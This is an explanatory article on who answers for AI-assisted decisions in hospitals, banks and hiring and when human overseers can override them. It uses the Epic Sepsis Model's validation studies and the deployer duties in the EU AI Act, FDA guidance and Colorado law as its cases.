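# Deployer responsibility and human override of AI decisions in high-stakes settings

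## Developers, deployers and the people who oversee AI decisions

Hospitals, insurers, courts, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives treatment, money, work or bail. Deployer responsibility is the share of responsibility for these decisions that falls on the organisation using the system rather than the company that built it. Human override occurs when a person prevents the system's output from deciding the result, either by rejecting, changing or reversing the output or by stopping the system. The two are linked because the organisation using the system largely determines whether anyone working there can override it.

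A hospital might buy a tool to find bleeding in head scans. For each scan, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist sees the score, looks at the images and reports to the emergency department, where doctors treat or discharge the patient. The company that built the tool is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is the overseer and the patient is the affected person.

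EU law has its own word for the developer. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The radiologist is therefore not the deployer, since she works under the hospital's authority, though a doctor who bought the same tool for her own practice would be. A hospital that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is provider and deployer at once. In the United States the roles usually fall to separate organisations. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in American hospitals, report that 79% of hospitals use predictive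 models from the vendor of their electronic health records. (They also report that only 65% of hospitals use predictive models at all, so the 79% probably refers to those that do.)

The overseer's role is less clear-cut than the example suggests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. In a similar head-scan case, the paper classes the front-line radiologist as a user of the tool. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Many organisations make the same person both user and overseer, so whoever relies on the tool to get through the day's scans is also the main check on it.

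Each party controls different things. The developer chose the training data (the past scans from which the tool learned), the design of the model and the layout of the radiologist's screen, including whether it has a button for disagreeing. The hospital decides whether to use the tool and for which patients. It also sets or accepts the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a scan. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The hospital also decides how many radiologists are on duty, how long each has per scan and whether a flagged scan moves up the queue. The radiologist controls her report on the scan in front of her. The patient controls very little until a decision has been made. He can then complain or appeal, if he knows there is something to appeal against. People do not always know that an automated system took part in a decision about them,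 according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

An AI tool can pass every test its developer ran and still miss bleeds in a hospital because someone set the threshold too high or left one radiologist to cover the night. The developer could not have found either fault by examining the software.

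### Forms of override

Override covers several acts, and they differ in who can perform them and in whether they come in time.

| Form of override | Who can do it in the hospital | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to use the system | The hospital, for all patients; the radiologist, for one scan, if the hospital lets her | Before there is an output, and so before the output can do harm |
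| Rejecting or changing one output | The radiologist | Before harm, if she acts before treatment follows the output |
| Stopping the system | The hospital, or an overseer whom it authorises | Before harm to later patients, too late for those whose scans the tool has already misread |
| Reversing a decision on appeal | Whoever hears the patient's challenge | After the decision, and often after the harm |

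The earliest way to override an AI system is to decline to use it. This option is the easiest to forget because the decision happens in a purchasing meeting. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should keep it out of production until someone has dealt with the risks. A hospital skips this step if it buys a poor tool and relies on radiologists to catch the errors.

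When most people speak of a human in the loop, they mean someone who can reject a single output. The EDPS regards oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But there may be less time to step in than it seems. If the tool orders the queue of scans, a wrong "no bleed" result has already made the patient wait longer by the time the radiologist opens the images. The same paper gives a parallel from policing, where a system that selects people for arrest and search has already harmed the innocent ones by the time an officer reviews the case and releases them.

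Rejecting an output also leaves the fault in place for the next patient. A power to stop the whole system addresses this. The EDPS calls it "stop-the-line" authority and wants operators to be able to use it when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. That protection matters because few radiologists would switch off a hospital-wide tool on a suspicion if they expected to have to defend the decision to an annoyed manager.

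Appeals come last, and how much they can repair depends on the decision. An appeal cannot undo a missed haemorrhage, but an insurer that wrongly refused to pay can pay later, and if the treatment can wait, the appeal may succeed before the patient's health suffers.

### What an overseer needs

A person can have the formal power to override an AI system without being able to use it. In the interdisciplinary paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning that she can take some action that would avert the harm; epistemic access, meaning that she knows the harm is coming and which action would avert it; self-control, meaning that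 she is able to decide on that action and carry it out; and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do so.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the radiologist marks the tool's "no bleed" as wrong, but the emergency department's screen shows only the tool's result, and her correction goes into a field that nobody there reads. She has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, meaning that she seems able to influence the outcome but cannot. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive. If she could phone the emergency department but would fall behind on her other scans, she has causal power, though the hospital has made it hard to use.

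Some people overseeing public bodies' algorithms have lacked the authority to intervene, and others have been discouraged from using it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above.

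Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The radiologist needs to know roughly what the tool is doing, what can go wrong with it, how she can intervene and what will follow if she does. If nobody has told her that the hospital raised the threshold last month, she will find the absence of a flag more reassuring than she should, and she will have no reason to press the override button, even if it works. Sterz and colleagues add that knowing a system's input can matter as much as being able to interpret its output. They criticise the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, because its list of overseers' abilities includes interpreting the output but leaves out knowledge of the input. In the hospital, for example, the radiologist might need to know that the tool received an incomplete set of images.

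Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course open to her and follow through. Exhaustion and tedium take it away. The paper's example is a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander. A radiologist near the end of a night shift, on her two-hundredth normal scan, is in much the same position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, also causes harm in these situations. It grows with the quality of the tool, because attention to something that is nearly always right feels wasted, and Sterz and colleagues note that shifting attention elsewhere is rational in such cases.

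The EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces Sterz and colleagues' "self-control" with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override an AI decision when appropriate, without fear of consequences from the employer. This shifts the emphasis from the overseer's state of mind to her managers' conduct. The EDPS version is probably more useful for a hospital writing a policy, but the original better explains why an exhausted radiologist is a weaker safeguard than a rested one with the same authority.

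The last condition is that the overseer has fitting intentions. A radiologist may be alert, see that the output is wrong and be able to change it, yet let it stand because the hospital ranks its staff by scans per hour and requires a written justification for every disagreement with the tool. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that such reporting duties can backfire, because overseers who doubt that they could explain an override may not make one. The EDPS gives a national example in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched welfare recipients' declared income against tax data and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. The same paper reports experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400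 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The radiologist controls little of this. The hospital decides where her corrections go, what she learns about the tool, how long her shifts are and what her managers reward, and the developer decides most of the rest. Even her motivation depends partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops and the psychology of work, concedes that no designer can stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but argues that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

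The account has limits, which the paper acknowledges. It relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and the paper gives no measure of how much knowledge or attention is enough for a given task. The paper defends this vagueness on the ground that a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. That seems right, but it leaves every deployer to work out the standard for itself.

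### Who answers for the result

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the hospital routes the radiologist's corrections into a field that nobody reads, she is not morally responsible for the missed bleed. The hospital may well be, since it controlled the routing and could have known about it. If both met the conditions, both are responsible. Some evidence suggests that overseers see their own position in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A court or a medical board need not share these perceptions, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the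 law.

Several bodies might examine the missed bleed. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Legal liability concerns who must compensate the patient or his family. Professional accountability concerns the radiologist's duties as a doctor, and a disciplinary body would ask whether she read the scan as a competent colleague would have. Institutional governance is the hospital's responsibility and covers who approved the tool, who set the threshold and who was supposed to count the misses. Regulatory oversight belongs to public authorities, which may check whether the company was allowed to sell the tool and whether the hospital met any legal duties it had as a deployer.

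The answers need not agree. A court could clear the radiologist even if the hospital's governance had been dreadful, and a regulator could find that everyone had complied with the rules while the patient's family still had a good claim. Conteh and colleagues complain that people often conflate such categories. Their own list has the vendor's obligations where Agyei's has regulatory oversight, and the developer's duties to its customer are a separate matter. In one study they reviewed, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing clots in the lung, yet it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* likewise could not tell whether the clinician who accepted a recommendation, the hospital that approved the tool, the developer or the regulator would answer for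 harm to a patient.

Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for this gap in who has which task and whether anyone performs it, not for an absence of law. In practice, the nearest doctor tends to fill the gap. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "responsibility paradox" in which professional accountability and the final decision formally stay with the individual physician, while systems she did not design and cannot fully inspect shape what she decides. They argue this point rather than measure it, and they write about tools that generate whole clinical narratives, but the radiologist with her probability score is in a milder version of the same position. They also distinguish final decision authority from control, which is the immediate ability to intervene on a particular output. The radiologist has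 authority because she signs the report, but whether she has control depends on the software's interface, her working conditions on that shift and her manager.

Hospitals, welfare agencies, courts, insurers and carmakers have all had cases like the missed bleed. These cases raise the same questions of why deployment needs its own oversight if the developer has already tested the system, what makes an override workable for the person who is supposed to use it, and who is accountable when it is unworkable.

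## A hospital sepsis alert: why testing by the developer is not enough

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses in its first hours, so hospitals screen for it. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool built into Epic Systems' electronic health record. Epic is the developer and each hospital is a deployer. Epic tested the model on patients from three health systems. When researchers at another hospital tested it on their own patients, it did much worse.

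### What the model does and what the hospital decides

Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of developing it. Epic built the first version by fitting a penalised logistic regression to records of 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. This method adds up weighted risk factors and keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. The factors include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

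Each health system chooses its own threshold for the sepsis score, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. When a patient's score passes that threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

The right threshold depends on who receives the alert, as Epic itself said in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A low threshold suits a rapid response team, whose job is to check many patients, while a higher one, with fewer false alarms, suits attending physicians and nurses. The hospital also decides what happens after an alert. A nurse may examine the patient at the bedside, a team may discuss the case, or the patient may go on a watchlist.

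### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two signs of systemic inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%) involved sepsis.

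The usual measure of how well such a model separates patients with sepsis from those without it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

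With the threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but they were just 7% of the sepsis cases. When the model missed a case, doctors had no alert to override. They had to notice the sepsis unaided, and the absence of an alert may have reassured them.

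Most of the gap seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore modelled sepsis as and when clinicians recognised it. His team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted, since an alert is of little use by then. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to a hospital or its patients, but he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

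The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

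Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they deploy it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but it means a hospital cannot rely on the developer's own results to predict how the model will perform there. Michigan was also not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version, covering more than 900,000 patients or encounters in total, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance.

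### One model in two hospitals

The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the hospital's patients as well as on the model. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Let c be the specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, and p the prevalence, the share of all patients who have sepsis. Then

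PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all patients the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. At Michigan, s was 0.33 and p was 0.066, and Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives c as 0.83. The PPV is then 0.0218 / (0.0218 + 0.1588), or 12%, which matches the published figure.

Suppose a second hospital uses the same model with the same threshold, sensitivity and specificity, but sepsis is half as common there. With p at 0.033, the PPV is 0.0109 / (0.0109 + 0.1644), or about 6%. For every 10,000 patients, staff in the first hospital would respond to about 1,800 alerts and find 218 cases, while staff in the second would respond to about 1,750 alerts and find 109.

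Halving the prevalence is a realistic assumption. Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 3.9% of encounters at academic hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system, 2.3% at its community hospitals and 0.9% at its critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

The calculation leaves out that sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Very sick patients have abnormal readings for many reasons, so sepsis may stand out less among them. A hospital with little sepsis could therefore make up through better specificity some of what it loses through low prevalence. Which effect is larger is hard to predict from the developer's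 test sites, so the hospital has to find out from its own patients.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, by Epic's count, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2021 results apply only to the first version, so they are still relevant to the hospitals that use it.

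Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model locally. The first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and the second between 0.82 and 0.92. On this measure, the new version was a real improvement, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

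The sites still differed a great deal. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each health system.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
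| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, yet more of its alerts were correct, because the model was much less likely to flag patients without sepsis there. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did.

Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. How often that count is missing depends partly on how fast the hospital draws and processes blood. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out. At Emory, the figure was 10%.

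Conditions like these can undermine even a tool that does very well in the laboratory. Agyei discusses diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand alongside the Epic model. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in 11 Thai clinics use a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Under the study's rules, those patients needed a referral to a specialist, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong, and some faced a long journey to get there. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

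### Thresholds, muted alerts and drift

Choosing a threshold is partly a staffing decision. Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters from one health system, then ran it there on 198,494 later encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At a higher threshold, it caught only 60% of cases, but 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That share did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

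These figures also depend on the definition of sepsis. The researchers used Sepsis-3, which is common in clinical research and which they had also used to train the model. When they instead applied the definition used for federal hospital quality reporting, 6.8% of alerts at the best-balanced threshold were correct. A hospital that buys the tool to improve its quality scores should therefore not judge it by its Sepsis-3 results.

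Clinicians also meet more alerts than a count of patients suggests, since the model keeps rescoring everyone. At Tufts, where the researchers tested the second version without local tuning, 14.5% of patients who reached the threshold had sepsis. But when Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of the positive ones were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. At that rate a clinician who dismisses an alert is nearly always right, and the habit of dismissing them makes the exception easy to miss. (How clinicians respond to wrong outputs is a question that researchers have tested in experiments.)

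Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 paper because they calculated that eight hours of muting would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But the Tufts researchers found that eight-hour muting lowered the model's hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute this to early false alarms, which can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. The Tufts study is a preprint from a single regional system, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. A hospital should still test muting as carefully as the alert threshold, even though muting looks like a harmless convenience setting.

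A good result may not last, either. A model's performance can drift when the patients, data or software change. The alerts themselves can also cause drift, because they may lead doctors to order more blood cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 uses these orders to identify infection, so the model could appear more accurate only because staff respond to it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed close to historical levels. Dutta and colleagues found no drift over five and a half months in which clinicians did not see the scores. That is reassuring about the model's stability but gives little evidence of how staff would change their behaviour after launch.

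None of these evaluations measured whether patients were more likely to survive. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from the Epic model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert went live. They are cautious about this result because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and because greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert didn't help patients.

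### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review all such tools, although a hospital might expect it to. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA guidance issued in January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exemption.

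To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical references, and it must support a health professional's decision rather than drive it. Finally, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, rather than relying primarily on the software.

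The tool that looks for bleeding in head scans fails the first criterion, so it counts as a device and comes under the FDA's rules. A sepsis alert is a less clear case. It can work from records alone, but JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight, and sepsis is highly time-critical. The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis prediction tool from another developer. Whether a particular product comes under FDA oversight depends on its design and on what the developer claims for it, so a hospital should ask the vendor.

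The fourth criterion relies heavily on the clinician. Congress left this software outside device regulation on the basis that a professional can check its reasoning. The second Epic model combines 66 inputs across many decision trees, so a nurse who sees a score of 40 can check it only if the screen shows what raised the score and she has time during her shift to look.

The January guidance is likely to leave more of the checking to hospitals. It replaced a 2022 version that some in the industry had criticised as too restrictive, and *FDA loosens the reins* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2026) reports that the new version allows more products onto the market without prior FDA review. The FDA did not invite public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Even when the FDA reviews a tool before sale, it does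 not set each hospital's threshold or decide who responds to the alert.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask

Two private bodies have tried to fill part of this gap. The Joint Commission sets standards for American health care organisations and accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI. The two announced a partnership in June 2025 and published guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, later that year.

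They ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI and keep the governing board informed. Before buying, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it checked for bias and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After launch, the hospital should keep checking performance, more often for tools that influence clinical decisions. It should also train staff, tell the vendor about problems and report safety events confidentially to an independent body so other hospitals can learn from them.

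For the Epic model, this would mean that someone at the hospital regularly counts the alerts, how many were correct, and how many cases were missed. The guidance is voluntary, however, and asks hospitals to ensure that tools are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". A hospital could satisfy this wording by tuning a model and never measuring the result. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarises the request as testing on local data. That is the better standard, since the table above shows how far four locally tuned models can differ.

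### Can hospitals afford local validation?

The obvious objection to local testing is that only wealthy hospitals can do it. The Michigan and Mass General Brigham studies needed data scientists, clinicians and clean records from many thousands of patients. An editorial accompanying the 2021 study said that health systems need staff who can evaluate such tools in their own clinics, but many small hospitals have no such staff. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that health systems commonly deploy sepsis tools without validating them internally.

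Small hospitals are short of cases as well as money. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If one of them had 51 and the model caught 60% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Such a hospital could not tell a mediocre model from a good one without waiting years or pooling its data with other hospitals.

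The objection is convincing against requiring every hospital to produce a publishable study, but much weaker against requiring a basic check. A hospital can run the model silently for a few weeks, count the alerts staff would have received each day, and have a clinician review a sample of the flagged patients. Small numbers are less of a problem here because false alarms are plentiful even where sepsis is rare. The check would reveal a threshold that produces too many alerts for the night shift to handle, though it would not measure sensitivity precisely. Reviewing the records of patients who did develop sepsis would show some of the cases the model missed.

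The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI allow for limited resources. Hospitals can scale monitoring to the risk, use their existing quality and safety teams, and rely on vendors or other outside parties for some of the work. Shared studies are another route. The four health systems in the 2026 study analysed their own records separately and pooled only the results, and one of them, MetroHealth, is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. (It is also a large one with its own informatics researchers, so it does not prove that a rural hospital could do the same.)

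Vendor monitoring is probably the most realistic option for small hospitals, but the vendor's definition of sepsis can make an alert look better than it is. Epic's early figures looked good largely because of how Epic had defined sepsis, and a dashboard using the same definition would have looked good too. The hospital should at least define sepsis itself and ask to see missed cases as well as alerts. It can write both requirements into the contract before signing, while it still has some bargaining power. If the vendor refuses and the hospital cannot do the basic check itself, it has little reason to switch the alert on. Staff would have to deal with the false alarms, and the hospital would not know whether the alert was helping patients.

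## The EU AI Act and Colorado's 2026 law: what deployers must do

For an American hospital, testing how well a sepsis alert works on its own patients is largely voluntary. Two recent laws place duties on organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, such as those for lending and hiring, while they are in use. Colorado's 2026 law focuses on people who have already received an unfavourable decision and lets them ask for a human to review it. Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027 and most of the EU's on 2 December 2027 or later. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge an automated decision have to rely mainly on the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

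### A loan application under the EU Act

Suppose a bank in Germany uses a scoring system bought from a software company. An applicant asks for a €15,000 loan. The system scores her 41 out of 100 based on her income, debts and payment history, and recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the score and makes the decision. The software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer is the overseer.

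The system is high-risk because Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank cannot avoid this label just by having a loan officer review the score. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI oversight, Bauer (2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays high-risk if the person reviewing its output cannot in fact overturn it.

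*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system at all, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

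The loan officer's screen therefore has to show more than a number. She needs to know if the score rests on a very short credit history. She also needs to be able to approve the loan against the recommendation, so software that blocks every application below 50 points would probably not comply. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for lighter controls on a small overdraft than on a mortgage.

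The developer can build safeguards into the software and can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of every refusal close to the threshold. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

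The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the bank to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Training is the easiest to document. Authority means that the loan officer can approve a loan that the system recommends refusing. Support is vaguer, though it presumably includes enough time and someone to ask. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and does not mention performance targets. A bank that allows ninety seconds per file and pays bonuses for volume could document its training thoroughly and still have nobody who can override a score in practice.

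The bank also has duties beyond the single case. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it should not use five-year-old income records. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the public authority.

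If the bank found, for example, that the system refuses people from one district far more often than their repayment records justify, it would probably have to stop using the system rather than rely on loan officers to correct each score. (Banks do get special treatment on monitoring. The Act treats them as having met the general monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law, so much of the detail will come from there.)

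Bauer observes that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. He adds that regulators have trouble seeing this ability from outside. They can see that the bank assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that she could overturn a score. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the difficulty, but he is right that paperwork cannot settle the matter. An inspector would learn more from how often loan officers departed from the score and what happened to them and their decisions afterwards.

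### When the bank takes on more duties

Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A bank would do the last of these if it set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank loan applicants. The original developer then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and added fines for failing to cooperate.

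Even a company that wants to comply may struggle to get the information it needs. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a hypothetical hiring system with compliance and software staff from a bank. The system uses another company's language model to extract details from each CV, then scores how well they match the job description and ranks the candidates. Recruiters choose from the resulting shortlist. The company that assembled the system is legally responsible for it, but may not know enough about the underlying model to show that the system complies. The employer, whose recruiters have to oversee the system, knows even less about the model.

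The recruiters in this example can reject anyone the system wrongly shortlisted, but they may never see a good candidate whom it ranked 200th. An employer that wanted to catch both kinds of mistake would need to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications.

*Article 27* also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, lists public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. The bank in the example would have to describe how it intends to use the score, whom this may affect, what could go wrong, how its staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It would then notify the authority of the results. An ordinary private employer has no such duty when it screens job applicants, although being refused a job can harm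 a person as much as being refused a loan. Employers must, however, tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

If the bank refuses the loan, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help her find an error, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, and the Act gives no general right to have a person reconsider the original decision.

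### Which EU duties apply now

Articles 14, 25, 26 and 27 do not yet apply to the bank because the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. It set one date for the uses listed in Annex III and another for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus has since weakened |
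| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; on paper, Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 25, 26 and 27 for Annex III uses, such as credit, hiring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14, 25 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

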